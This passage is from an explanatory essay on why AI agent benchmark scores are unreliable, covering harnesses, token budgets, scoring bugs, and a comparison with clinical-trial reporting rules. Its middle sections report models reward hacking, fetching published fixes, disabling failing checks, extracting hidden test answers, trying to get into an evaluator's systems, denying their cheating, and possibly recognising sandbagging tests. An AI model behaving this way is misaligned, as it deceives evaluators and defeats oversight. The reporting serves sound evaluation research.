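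Huang and colleagues also report that GPT-6 Sol did better in Codex than in Qwen Code, 39.0% against 32.5%, but this again compares high effort, in Codex, with medium effort, in Qwen Code. With both at medium effort, Sol scored 32.5% in Qwen Code and 28.6% in Codex, a difference of three tasks. The fairest harness comparison in the benchmark is between Goose, Pi and Qwen Code, where Luna passed 17, 16 and 10 tasks respectively.

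How well an evaluator connects a harness to a benchmark can matter more than the choice of harness. The connection is an adapter, the code that passes the task to the agent and collects its work. Liu and Han cite Claw-SWE-bench, a comparison of five harnesses in which one scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one. Anyone who saw only the lower score could have mistaken poor integration for an incapable agent.

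In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) controlled the settings more closely. They gave three harnesses nearly identical system prompts and ran two models once on each of 50 command-line tasks. Pass rates for the same model differed by 0 to 8 points between harnesses. The largest gap, between Goose and OpenCode, had a 95% interval from −18 to 0 points. With 50 tasks, this result neither establishes a harness effect nor rules out a large one.

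### Which gaps exceed rerun noise

The next table compares some of these gaps with the differences that reruns alone could produce. The last column assumes that 13% of tasks flip between pass and fail across identical runs, which is the median on Liu and Han's hardest tasks. If two harnesses are equally good, their scores should differ by less than about 1.96 × √(0.13/*nk*) in 95% of comparisons, where *n* is the number of tasks and *k* the number of runs per harness.

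| Comparison | Tasks × runs | Gap (points) | Reruns alone (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues: Qwen3-Coder-Next, OpenHands and SWE-agent | 100 × 1 | 41 | up to 7 |
| Starace: Claude Opus 4.7, harder questions | 86 × 3 | 14 or 28 | up to 4 |
| Liu and Han: DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent | 45 × 2 | 14 | up to 7 |
| Liu and Han: Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent | 445 × 1 | 9 | up to 3 |
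| Huang and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Luna, Goose and Qwen Code | 77 × 1 | 9 | up to 8 |
| Vats and Golev: MiniMax M2.5, Goose and OpenCode | 50 × 1 | 8 | up to 10 |

The first four gaps are clearly larger than rerun noise, the fifth is borderline and the last is within it. These limits are approximate because flip rates vary between benchmarks. In Liu and Han's other tests, reruns flipped 4–6% of spreadsheet tasks and 14–17% of data-analysis tasks. The limits apply only to a single comparison chosen in advance. Someone who tests six harnesses and reports the widest of the 15 possible gaps will exceed them more often by chance, though not by 34 points.

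A difference larger than the noise shows only that something in the configuration affected the results. In these studies it could have been a time limit, a set of tools or a rule for handling cut-off replies, and an evaluator could change any of these without changing the harness's name.

### Token budgets

Harnesses can use very different numbers of tokens even when they pass about as many tasks. In Liu and Han's study, the most expensive harness cost less than 10% more than the cheapest with some models, and three to four times as much with another. Vats and Golev report that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. That ratio may be too high, because Goose's total for one model works out at about 750 tokens per turn, which is implausibly low for an agent that must resend its instructions and history with each call. Vats and Golev acknowledge that differences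 in token accounting may contribute to the gap.

A tight token limit can turn such differences in token use into differences in score. In Liu and Han's first run, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash passed between 82.7% and 82.9% of tasks in all three harnesses. Liu and Han then rescored the same runs, counting as failures those that had used more than about 7,900 output tokens. The pass rate fell to 53.5% in Claude Code, 49.2% in OpenCode and 33.7% in mini-SWE-agent. The score was lower in harnesses where the model typically wrote more text.

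For cyberattacks, the budget can determine whether a test detects a capability. UK AISI and Irregular, a security company, gave models much larger budgets than evaluations usually allow, up to 50 million tokens in UK AISI's tests and 1,000 turns in Irregular's. Models solved about 8% of UK AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more from the increase than older ones. A small fixed budget therefore understates the capabilities of the newest models most, and makes progress look slower than it is.

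In UK AISI's tests, each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. If a model succeeds at a rate *S*₀ with budget *B*₀, and each doubling adds *g* points, its success rate with budget *B* is roughly

*S*₀ + *g* log₂(*B*/*B*₀)

In UK AISI's example, the score rises from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million. The budget doubles about 4.6 times over that range, so *g* is about 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, a test that stopped at 10 million tokens would give a score of about 17.5%. The rise must eventually level off because scores can't exceed 100%, but a single score doesn't show where that will happen.

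In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, UK AISI found that performance did not level off as the token budget grew. It tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two simulated networks, one requiring a 32-step attack on a company and the other a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59% in relative terms. An attacker could get such a gain by spending more money, without any new technique.

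A large budget is useful only if the harness can keep a long attempt going. UK AISI's 50-million-token tests used compaction, which shortens the attempt's history and also helped GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's simulated networks. But Hu, Zhang and colleagues found that adding context compression to a simple coding harness could make agents worse at writing whole programs. Evaluators therefore need to test the method for shortening the history along with the budget.

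UK AISI's long attempts cost about $10 each on average at the 50-million-token limit, and none cost more than $60. Evaluations become expensive because they run many tasks several times each. Irregular proposes choosing a budget by cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This figure is high when the budget is too small for the model to finish, falls as successes appear, and rises again once extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that will fail. Its lowest value is a sensible estimate of what an attack costs. The budget that produces this value may still be too small for a worst-case safety test, since a well-funded attacker could pay for longer attempts.

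There is less evidence outside cybersecurity. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, UK AISI also found that success on software tasks rose by about 25% when the token budget increased from 1 million to 10 million. But UK AISI cites results from the evaluation group METR that suggest the gains may not continue at high budgets for all software tasks.

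Raising the token limit also can't fix a test that has become too easy. UK AISI estimates the length of task a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. Even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded at nearly all of the longest tasks in its suite, which take an expert up to 12 hours, so the results could no longer put a firm upper limit on either model's ability.

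### Memory, time limits and new versions of a test

The computer that runs an agent's commands can change the score too. Anthropic's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* reports an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six settings for computing resources. The score differed by 6 points between the tightest and loosest settings (p < 0.01), more than the gap between leading models on many leaderboards.

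Terminal-Bench tasks specify how much memory and processing power the agent should have, but evaluators enforce this differently. Some treat the specified amount as a guaranteed minimum and let the agent temporarily use more. Others also treat it as a hard limit, so a brief spike in memory use can end the run. Infrastructure errors caused 5.8% of runs to fail under strict limits, 2.1% with three times the specified resources, and 0.5% with no limit.

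Crashes explain only part of the effect on scores. Tripling the resources removed most of the errors, yet the change in scores stayed within the noise, which suggests that many of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Scores rose clearly only beyond three times the specification, where extra resources helped agents solve problems they couldn't solve before, according to ZenML's summary of the experiment, *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026). For example, an agent with spare memory can install a large software library that a tight limit would rule out, so its score reflects the better computer as well as the model.

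Network access can have a similar effect. OpenCode downloads its search program when an agent first needs it, and the download fails on a machine without internet access. Liu and Han installed the program in advance for their main results. Without it, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's pass rate on the hardest tasks was 11 percentage points lower, although a difference of five tasks out of 45 could also be due to chance.

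The Terminal-Bench team used Anthropic's method to set the limits for version 4.0. It ran the tasks with plenty of spare resources and then chose settings that didn't affect the final results. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which leading models rarely or never reach. Vats and Golev stopped each run after 15 minutes, and 10 of OpenCode's 50 runs with MiniMax M2.5 failed because they ran out of time.

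The team also corrected 19 tasks and removed eight. Two had become too easy, two provoked refusals, two had public solutions, and two had quality or compatibility problems. Most of the remaining errors are refusals and replies that exceed the output limit. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes hit that limit, and the team hadn't turned on a setting that allows replies of up to 128,000 tokens, so the model's score may still depend partly on a limit that the evaluator could raise.

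Changes like these make old and new scores incomparable, so Terminal-Bench's version number now shows what evaluators have to redo. If the first digit changes, they have to run the agents again, because the tasks, prompts, tools or computing resources have changed. If the second changes, only the grading is different, so they can regrade their existing runs. If the third changes, old results are still valid. Giving agents more memory therefore changes the first digit, even if every question stays the same.

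## Faults found in logs and corrected results

The Terminal-Bench team changed its limits on purpose and gave the new results a new version number. In other evaluations, the setup changed the result without anyone intending it, and the evaluators found out only when they or their reviewers read the logs. Like case reports in medicine, their accounts can show that a fault happens and how it works, but not how common it is, because such faults go unreported when nobody checks the logs.

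### A different model under the same name

Gringras has no sycophancy results for Gemini 3 Pro because the answers recorded under that name came from the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. The study excluded all 2,000 of these answers, which covered 500 questions in four setups. They made up only 3% of the study's records but were all of its sycophancy data for Gemini 3 Pro, so Gringras could not calculate a corrected score. Gringras also removed 66 GPT-5.2 records whose stored prompt belonged to a different question.

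*G*, which estimates how reliably a combined safety score separates models, rose from 0.00 to 0.25 after the exclusions. The wrong model can't account for all of that change, because Gringras also excluded several hundred empty answers and the later calculation omits Gemini entirely.

Even when the right model answers, the service used to reach it can affect the score. Gringras reached Gemini 3 Pro through two Google services and through OpenRouter, which passes requests on to other providers. On multiple-choice questions, 3.0% of the answers through OpenRouter were unreadable, compared with 0.6% through each Google service. The OpenRouter calls had an output limit of 1,024 tokens, which may explain some of the difference.

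Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, tried to catch substitutions before they could affect the data. Before each stage of the experiment, a program checked the name of the model that the provider was serving and prompted the model for its training cutoff date. A DeepSeek model returned July 2023, October 2023 and July 2024 on different occasions, so Arjmandi began treating a model's answers about itself only as a hint.

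The check itself was faulty at first because it tested OpenRouter's default route, while the experiment used a route fixed to one provider, DeepInfra. Arjmandi changed the check to test that exact route. A check at the start of a stage can still miss a switch partway through, such as a fallback on Anthropic's API.

### Bugs in scoring code

In a side experiment, Gringras gave factual questions about AI to agents built with commercial frameworks. Scores for two of the frameworks, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK, appeared to differ by 48 percentage points because a line of scoring code searched each reply for a capital letter standing alone. When a reply began with a phrase like "I can determine", the code counted the pronoun "I" as the chosen option. The bug affected the Agents SDK far more because its replies averaged 765 characters, while CrewAI's were usually a single letter.

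Once the code accepted only the letters A to E, the gap shrank to 15 points. Gringras attributes the remaining gap to how the replies were formatted. Gringras found the bug by reading the raw replies next to their scores. The study's main statistical check, which repeats the analysis under many different assumptions, hadn't caught it. Such a check is unlikely to catch a bug if every version of the analysis starts from the same wrong scores.

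The same reading turned up another false result, that the frameworks made the models dramatically more biased. The code that loaded the bias questions had left out the answer options, including "unknown", so none of the four models ever chose it in any of the three frameworks. Both false results had a plausible explanation, and Gringras thinks they would have convinced anyone who didn't read the prompts and replies.

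The main experiment's scoring code accepted only valid options, so the pronoun bug didn't affect it, but its results still depended on which letter it read. Llama 4 often discusses several options before it settles on one. Reading the last valid letter in its replies instead of an earlier one raised its accuracy on a set of BBQ questions from 76.7% to 93.0%, a bigger change than most of the scaffold effects in the study.

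### A cost result that depended on double counting

Arjmandi compared the harnesses that Anthropic and OpenAI make for their own models with deepagents, a harness that works with models from many companies. In the August 2026 version of the paper, deepagents cost 2.6 times as much per solved task as Anthropic's harness with Claude Opus 4.8, and 1.8 times as much as OpenAI's with GPT-5.5. Arjmandi withdrew both figures in the September revision and gave new estimates of 1.3 to 1.6 times for Opus and 1.2 times for GPT-5.5.

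The error came from cached tokens, which are parts of the input that the provider has stored from an earlier call and charges less for. Some software includes them in the input total, and some reports them separately. Arjmandi's code added them to the total whenever it found them under certain names, which was right for Anthropic's harness but counted them twice for deepagents. In Arjmandi's example, a run uses 1,000 input tokens, including 900 read from the cache and 50 written to it. The faulty code recorded 1,950 input tokens, so the share read from the cache appeared to be 46% instead of 90%.

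A review after the study found the fault, and Arjmandi traced it by comparing the cost records with the raw usage data from each run. Arjmandi then compared the corrected costs with the money that had left the provider accounts. For OpenAI, they agreed to within 2–4%. For Anthropic, the corrected estimate was more than a quarter too low, probably because 58 runs had ended without recording their usage. It is therefore still unclear which harness costs less with Opus. If all the missing money was spent on Anthropic's own harness, deepagents cost about 0.7 times as much as that harness. If it was all spent on deepagents, deepagents cost 2.3 times as much.

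The double counting also affected a test of whether limiting the length of tool output would save money. Arjmandi had concluded that it would not, partly because the share of cached input stayed at 48%. The bug had produced that figure, and the revised paper calls the test inconclusive.

The August version also wrongly said that runs that reached the 20-minute time limit counted as failures. The records showed that the grader had tested whatever code existed when time ran out, and 22 of the 81 runs had passed. With Opus, deepagents reached the limit in 32 of 160 runs and Anthropic's harness in one. Under the rule the paper described, deepagents would have scored about 43% instead of 50%, and Anthropic's harness would have led by almost 6 points instead of trailing by about 1. The published scores were correct for the rule in the code, but readers would have misunderstood what they measured.

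### Published answers within the agent's reach

Many coding benchmarks use real bugs that developers fixed years ago. The fix is usually on the web, and sometimes in the history files that come with the project. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han report that 71% of their early DeepSeek and Qwen attempts with web access fetched the published fix, and that they discarded those runs.

CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, found far fewer cases when it searched its own logs in 2025. It had run five models once each on 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, with internet access to install software. OpenAI's o3 had passed two tasks after reading a newer version of the code. OpenAI's o4-mini had passed five by satisfying the tests without properly fixing the problem, in one case by disabling the check that was failing. Removing these passes would lower o3's score by 0.4 points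 and o4-mini's by 1.0.

The two reports show that an open network connection can make almost no difference to a coding score or can make most of the runs unusable. Averaging their findings would not give a typical rate, because Liu and Han count every attempt that fetched a fix, while CAISI counts only passes that a person confirmed. The models were also different, and CAISI warns that its search could have missed cases.

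CAISI also found cases that did not involve the web. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, agents found a solution string accidentally left in a configuration file. On CVE-Bench, an agent has to exploit a particular known flaw in a server, but the grader checks only whether the expected damage occurs. One task called for a specially written request that would trap the server in an endless loop. GPT-4o instead sent the server random data until it stopped responding, and passed. Several models found loopholes in the same few tasks. CAISI's version of the test has only 15 tasks, so each one is worth almost 7 points.

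### What happened when Cursor closed the routes

Finding that an agent looked up an answer doesn't show how much the lookup raised its score, because the agent might have solved the task anyway. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain measured both how often agents looked up answers and how much this raised their scores, for Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools. An AI auditor read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of coding tasks, without being told which attempts had passed. It concluded that the model had retrieved the fix in 63% of the successful attempts.

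Jain then reran the benchmark in a stricter harness. It removed the project's history before the agent started and blocked internet access, except to approved sites that supply software packages. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

Opus's score fell by much less than 63% in the strict harness. If the audited attempts are the ones behind the 87.1%, about 637 of them passed, and about 401 of those used a retrieved fix. In the strict harness, about 534 passed. If the 236 tasks Opus had solved without a lookup all passed again, it also solved about 298 of the 401 it had previously looked up, or roughly three quarters. Counting every pass that used a lookup as a failure would have cut its score to about 32%, far below its score in the strict harness.

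The stricter harness also changed the models' ranking on SWE-bench Multilingual, a similar benchmark that covers more programming languages. Jain lists 18 combinations of model and reasoning effort, including these four.

| Model and effort | Standard harness | Strict harness | Rank, standard | Rank, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, maximum | 91.2% | 82.0% | 1 | 1 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 9 | 18 |
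| GPT-5.5, extra high | 77.8% | 74.4% | 11 | 13 |
| Opus 4.6, maximum | 76.3% | 76.1% | 15 | 8 |

Opus 4.6's score barely changed, which suggests that the strict harness doesn't make the tasks much harder for a model that rarely looks up answers. Newer models may still lose some legitimate help, such as online documentation, and part of each gap could be random variation between runs. Cursor has a commercial interest in the comparison because it promotes its own private benchmark, but the result was worst for Cursor's own model.

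Jain concludes that newer, more sophisticated models cheat far more. The Claude results fit that conclusion, but the GPT results don't, because GPT-5.5 lost slightly less than GPT-5.4 at the same effort. In cybersecurity tests, UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat. AISI suspects that training methods matter more.

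### How to score a run that cheated

METR reports a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that the model is predicted to complete half the time. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.4's results first gave a time horizon of about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, in which the model exploited a shortcut in the task or its scoring. Without those successes, the estimate was about 6 hours.

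How cheating was scored mattered much more for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) estimated the model's time horizon at 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40 hours) when cheating counted as failure, and at over 270 hours when it counted as success. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal what was in the hidden tests.

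The estimate can move this far because it comes from a curve. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the group fits a logistic curve to the successes and failures and reads off where it crosses 50%. On a logarithmic scale of task length, the curve is

*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the time horizon and *b* sets how steeply success declines. Take an invented model that completes 90% of one-hour tasks and 40% of 16-hour tasks. A curve through those two points gives a time horizon of about 10 hours. If reviewers instead accept enough disputed runs to raise the second figure to 70%, the curve becomes flatter and crosses 50% at about 91 hours, far beyond the longest task in the test. METR itself warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

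Leaving out the disputed runs would have discarded data from some of the most informative tasks, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains. Counting them as failures, METR's usual rule, keeps a model from getting credit for work it didn't do. But Cursor's rerun suggests that a model can often solve a task it cheated on, so the rule may understate what the model can do. In a test for dangerous capabilities, understating them is riskier than overstating them. Closing the loophole and running the task again would give better evidence than any rule for scoring the old run, but evaluators may not have time to do this before a release.

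The harness may also encourage cheating. METR believes the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. Jain saw more attempts to cheat when the instructions told the model to work without stopping. Codex's instructions contain a similar demand, and Feng, Xiong and colleagues suspected that those instructions made GLM-5.3 cause more harm.

### Transcript review

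Most of these corrections depended on someone reading transcripts, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. METR runs each task six times, which produces about 1,000 runs per model, too many to read in full. It uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, which several people then review to decide whether to change the scores. METR also checks whether the model ran out of tokens before finishing, a fault that lowers scores and that a search for cheating would miss. The whole evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks, although the runs could in theory finish in a day.

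Human review of flagged runs removes false alarms, but it can't recover cases that the first search missed. AISI estimated how many cases its AI monitor misses by testing it on examples of cheating that people had already identified. That estimate could be too low for subtler cheating, since people had been able to spot all of the test examples. AISI treats its counts as lower bounds. It also reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and knows of no published result that includes a successful cheat it failed to catch.

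Asking a model whether it cheated is a poor substitute for reading the logs. Every model in the institute's analysis tried to cheat on some of the cybersecurity tasks, but the models didn't reliably admit it when asked, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. Some models considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

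An attempt to cheat can also point to a fault in the test. A configuration mistake made one of the institute's tasks impossible. The model kept looking for a workaround and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. A summary of scores would have shown only a failure, which a reader could have taken as evidence that the model lacked the skill. CAISI found that failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones. All 14 models in its Cybench logs tried at least once to guess a solution string, and none succeeded. Failed attempts don't inflate a capability score, but they help show how a model tends to behave.

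Reviewers also need records that link each score to the exact request behind it. Gringras had a second model check a sample of the judge's verdicts, but the resulting 3,975 rows didn't include a request identifier. For 905 of them, more than one saved request could have produced the verdict.

### Setups that look like tests

A model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, and the setup can give it clues. OpenAI describes a test of GPT-5.5 by Apollo Research, a group that studies deception in AI systems. Apollo checked whether the model would deliberately do badly when it understood that high scores might lead developers to remove some of its abilities or block its release. GPT-5.5 still scored 100% on two versions of a question set and 99.6% on another task.

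Apollo then reviewed the model's reasoning and found at least moderate signs in 52% of the samples that the model recognised an alignment test, compared with 0% in the comparison condition. The model may have scored high because it had no inclination to underperform, or because it recognised the test and adjusted its behaviour. The difference between the conditions suggests that the test scenario itself prompted the suspicion, so one way to investigate would be to make the stakes less conspicuous and see whether the behaviour changes.

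Much smaller details can have the same effect. In one of Jain's examples, an agent had to fix a bug reported in 2019 in jq, a data-processing tool. The evaluators had built the test machine after the developers fixed the bug, so the installed copy of jq worked correctly. When the agent couldn't reproduce the bug, it inferred that someone had already fixed it and started searching for the published fix. This clue probably made the score too high. In a test of honesty or restraint, a similar clue could make a model look better behaved than it is.

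Evidence of this awareness depends heavily on access to the model's reasoning. OpenAI has shared reasoning traces with METR and Apollo since GPT-5, but AISI didn't have full access to the traces of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 in its study of cheating. Claude Opus 4.7, which sets its own amount of reasoning, rarely wrote any for the actions that the monitor classed as cheating. A transcript that doesn't mention a test is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't recognise one.

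## How medical trials handle protocols, deviations and selective reporting

Clinical trials rarely go to plan. Patients miss doses, take other drugs or stop coming to appointments, and staff sometimes give the wrong treatment. Researchers then decide which patients to count and which results to publish. If they have already seen the data, they can choose whatever makes the treatment look best. Since the 1990s, journals, regulators and trial specialists have developed rules meant to expose such choices. Under these rules, researchers record their plan before the trial, log any departures from it, and account for every patient at the end.

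In an invented example, a drug company wants to test a new painkiller for knee arthritis. It plans to enrol 400 patients and assign each at random to the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Random assignment means the two groups differ at the start only by chance, so a large difference in pain at the end probably comes from the drug. The company is the trial's sponsor, and the doctors who run it at each clinic are the investigators.

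### Registration and the protocol

Before the first patient joins, the company enters the trial in a public registry such as ClinicalTrials.gov, which the US government opened in 2000. The entry includes the planned number of patients and the primary outcome, which is the main result used to judge whether the drug worked. Since 2005, leading medical journals have required trials to be registered before enrolment begins. Readers can therefore find out that a trial exists even if the company never publishes the results, and they can check whether the published outcome is the planned one.

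A trial's protocol is its full plan. *SPIRIT 2025 statement* (Chan, Boutron and colleagues, 2025) lists 34 items that every protocol should cover. A protocol that names pain as an outcome, for example, also has to give the measurement (a pain score from 0 to 100), the way the analysis uses it (change since the start), the way it combines patients (the share whose score falls by at least half) and the time point (week 12).

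These details matter because each one left open gives the researchers another chance to find a benefit. Suppose they could choose among three pain scales, two ways of analysing the scores and four time points. That makes 24 possible outcomes. If the drug does nothing and each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, the probability that at least one outcome looks significant is

1 − 0.95²⁴ ≈ 71%

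This assumes the 24 tests are independent. Pain scores from the same patients are correlated, so the actual probability would be lower, but still well above 5%.

Several SPIRIT items cover treatment that doesn't go to plan. The team states when a doctor may change or stop a patient's treatment, which other treatments patients may take, and what data it will collect from patients who stop early. It also decides beforehand which patients each analysis will include, which group they will be counted in, and how it will handle missing data. Each version of the protocol has a date and an identifier. SPIRIT covers only what a protocol has to describe, so a badly designed trial can still meet every item.

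Trial reports need to describe a treatment in more detail than the drug's name. *Better reporting of interventions* (Hoffmann, Glasziou and colleagues, 2014) cites an analysis of 262 chemotherapy trials in which only 11% gave complete details of the treatment and 16% omitted the drug's route of administration. In another study of 137 non-drug treatments, the published material adequately described 39% of them, and asking the researchers for more information raised this to only 59%.

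Hoffmann and colleagues developed a 12-item checklist, TIDieR, to fix this. It covers the materials and procedures, who delivers the treatment, how, where, when and how much. It applies equally to the comparison group, for which "usual care" is not a sufficient description. TIDieR also has separate items for three kinds of variation that are easy to confuse:

- **Tailoring** is planned variation between patients, such as raising a dose until pain falls below a set level.
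- **Modification** is an unplanned change to the treatment during the study.
- **Fidelity** is how closely the delivered treatment matched the intended one.

In one example of a modification, seven family doctors never got a study's software to work because of slow computers and poor internet connections, so they used a paper version and exchanged it with the research team by fax. A report that described only the software would have misled readers about what those doctors' patients received. Even a good protocol can't provide this information, because researchers can't complete the items on modification and actual delivery until the study is over.

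### Amendments and deviations

Two months into the knee trial, recruitment is slow because the protocol excludes anyone over 75. The company raises the limit to 80, and an ethics committee approves the change. This change is an amendment, and it applies to every patient who joins afterwards. The new protocol has a new version date, and the registry keeps the earlier entry. If a clinic enrols a 78-year-old before the committee approves the change, the enrolment is a deviation from the protocol still in force.

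The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and companies agree on common rules, defines a deviation as any departure from the protocol. It calls a deviation important if it might significantly affect the completeness, accuracy or reliability of the data, or a patient's rights, safety or well-being. Both definitions appear in *E3 Structure and Content of Clinical Study Reports Questions and Answers (R1)* (2013), which is the edition of ICH's answers about trial reports published by the FDA, the US drug regulator. The FDA's *Protocol Deviations for Clinical Investigations of Drugs, Biological Products, and Devices* (2024), still a draft in August 2026, also adopts them. US regulations don't define "deviation".

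The next table applies the FDA's examples to the knee trial.

| Event | Important? |
|---|---|
| A patient comes to a visit slightly outside the allowed dates | Usually not |
| A patient forgets to initial one page of a signed consent form | Usually not |
| A clinic enrols a patient who doesn't have arthritis | Yes |
| A pharmacist gives a patient the wrong dose | Yes |
| A doctor learns too early which treatment a patient is getting | Yes |
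| Nobody records a patient's pain at week 12 | Yes |

Under EMA's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), the European edition of ICH's main rules for running trials, investigators document every deviation, explain the important ones and try to prevent them from recurring. The trial's sponsor sets the criteria for which deviations count as important. The FDA wants these criteria in the protocol, though the sponsor may update them during the trial.

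Even a change that protects patients counts as a deviation if investigators make it before it is approved. If the painkiller turned out to react dangerously with a common drug, investigators could immediately stop giving the painkiller to affected patients, but they would have to report the change. The FDA advises companies to build reasonable flexibility into the protocol, such as a range of dates for each visit, so that staff rarely have a reason to deviate from it on purpose.

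ICH also recommends setting limits for the trial as a whole. For example, the company might decide in advance to tolerate missing pain scores for up to 5% of patients. If more are missing, it has to investigate whether the trial has a systematic problem, and describe any problem and the remedy in its report. This helps the company find patterns that are easy to miss when judging each missing score separately.

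The FDA asks companies to discuss important deviations in the main text of the report they submit and to list every patient who had one. Companies also submit a data file of all deviations, with a field that marks which ones they considered important, so a reviewer can check their classification. They leave out administrative lapses that the protocol doesn't cover, such as a missing signature on a staff list, because logging every one would inflate the count.

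### The flow diagram and the published report

Readers of a medical journal see less of a trial than the regulator does. The main standard for what journal articles should report is CONSORT, which trial specialists first published in 1996. The latest version, *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), has 30 items and a diagram of what happened to the patients. In AI research, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) cites CONSORT as a precedent for its own reporting standard.

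In the knee trial, the diagram starts with the 520 people the clinics assessed. Of these, 80 didn't meet the criteria and 40 declined, which leaves 400 patients, 200 in each group. The diagram then shows how many in each group received the intended treatment, how many dropped out or were excluded and why, and how many were in the analysis of the primary outcome.

Reports need to give the reasons for withdrawal so that readers can account for every patient. The FDA's 2013 document includes an example in which 340 patients receive one treatment, 281 complete the study and 59 withdraw. Twenty withdraw because of an adverse event, 12 at their own request, 10 because of a protocol deviation, 6 because they fail to return, 1 because the treatment doesn't work well enough, and 10 for other reasons. If a report gave results for only the 281 and included no diagram, readers might not realise that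 about a third of the withdrawals came from adverse events.

Under CONSORT, authors also report and explain important changes made after the trial began, including any unplanned outcomes or analyses. They describe the treatment as patients actually received it. For each outcome, they give the number of patients in the analysis and the number with available data, which differ when researchers fill in missing results. CONSORT doesn't require a full log of deviations, so a journal article can meet the standard by summarizing how closely patients and staff followed the plan.

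### Intention-to-treat and per-protocol analysis

Under ICH guidance, a protocol deviation doesn't automatically remove a patient from the analysis. Researchers usually choose between an intention-to-treat analysis, which keeps every patient in the group they were randomly assigned to, whatever happened later, and a per-protocol analysis, which includes only patients who followed the protocol.

The two can give different answers. Suppose that in the knee trial 60 patients stop taking the drug, mostly because of nausea, and 10 stop taking the placebo. All 400 patients still come to the final visit, where the team counts those whose pain has fallen by at least half.

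| Patients | Drug | Placebo | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished the treatment | 74 of 140 (53%) | 78 of 190 (41%) | +12 |
| Stopped early | 6 of 60 (10%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | −10 |
| All assigned | 80 of 200 (40%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 0 |

The per-protocol analysis uses the first row and finds a benefit of 12 percentage points, with a p-value of about 0.03. The intention-to-treat analysis uses the last row and finds no benefit.

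One explanation is that the drug doesn't relieve pain. If frail patients were both more prone to nausea and less likely to improve, the drug's side effects removed them from the first row. The placebo group kept its frail patients, so the comparison was no longer fair. Another explanation is that the drug helps people who can tolerate it, while those who stop taking it do worse than they would have on the placebo. The table can't distinguish between these explanations, because nobody knows which patients in the placebo group would have felt sick on the drug.

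The Coronary Drug Project, a heart trial, compared clofibrate, a cholesterol drug, with a placebo. In 1980 its researchers reported that 15.0% of the men who took at least 80% of their clofibrate died within five years, against 24.6% of those who took less. The placebo group showed a similar gap, with 15.1% against about 28%, and an inactive pill can't have prevented those deaths. The men who took their pills reliably must have differed in other ways that affected their survival, so the gap in the clofibrate group was not strong evidence for the drug. Among all the men assigned to each group, mortality was almost the same, at 20.0% on clofibrate and 20.9% on placebo.

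Intention-to-treat analysis protects the random assignment, but it measures the effect of assigning a treatment, which can be much smaller than the effect of taking it. This is a problem when a company wants to show that a new drug is about as good as an existing one. Suppose the old drug relieves pain in 60% of patients who take it and the new one in 40%. If half of each group stops early and 20% of those patients get relief anyway, the overall rates are 40% and 30%. Poor adherence has shrunk the difference between the drugs from 20 percentage points to 10. Researchers running such trials therefore often report a per-protocol analysis as well, despite its risk of bias.

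The labels alone are also ambiguous, since researchers have used "intention-to-treat" for analyses that leave out patients who never took a dose or have no final measurement. Under CONSORT, authors should state exactly who is in each analysis, and in which group.

### Estimands and intercurrent events

The two analyses disagree partly because they address different questions, and many trial reports don't include the question the researchers meant to ask. An estimand is an exact description of the treatment effect a trial aims to estimate. According to *Eliminating Ambiguous Treatment Effects Using Estimands*, stating the estimand saves readers from having to infer that effect from the methods and possibly getting it wrong. The idea is older, but ICH made it a formal part of trial design in November 2019 with the addendum E9(R1), which the FDA published in the US as *E9(R1) Statistical Principles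 for Clinical Trials* (2021).

*Current developments of the estimand concept* lists the five attributes of an estimand. In the knee trial they might be:

- **Treatments:** the new painkiller for 12 weeks, compared with a placebo.
- **Population:** adults up to 80 years old with arthritis of the knee.
- **Variable:** whether a patient's pain score has fallen by at least half at week 12.
- **Summary:** the difference between the two groups in the share of patients who reach that target.
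- **Intercurrent events:** a rule for each event that could change what the pain score means.

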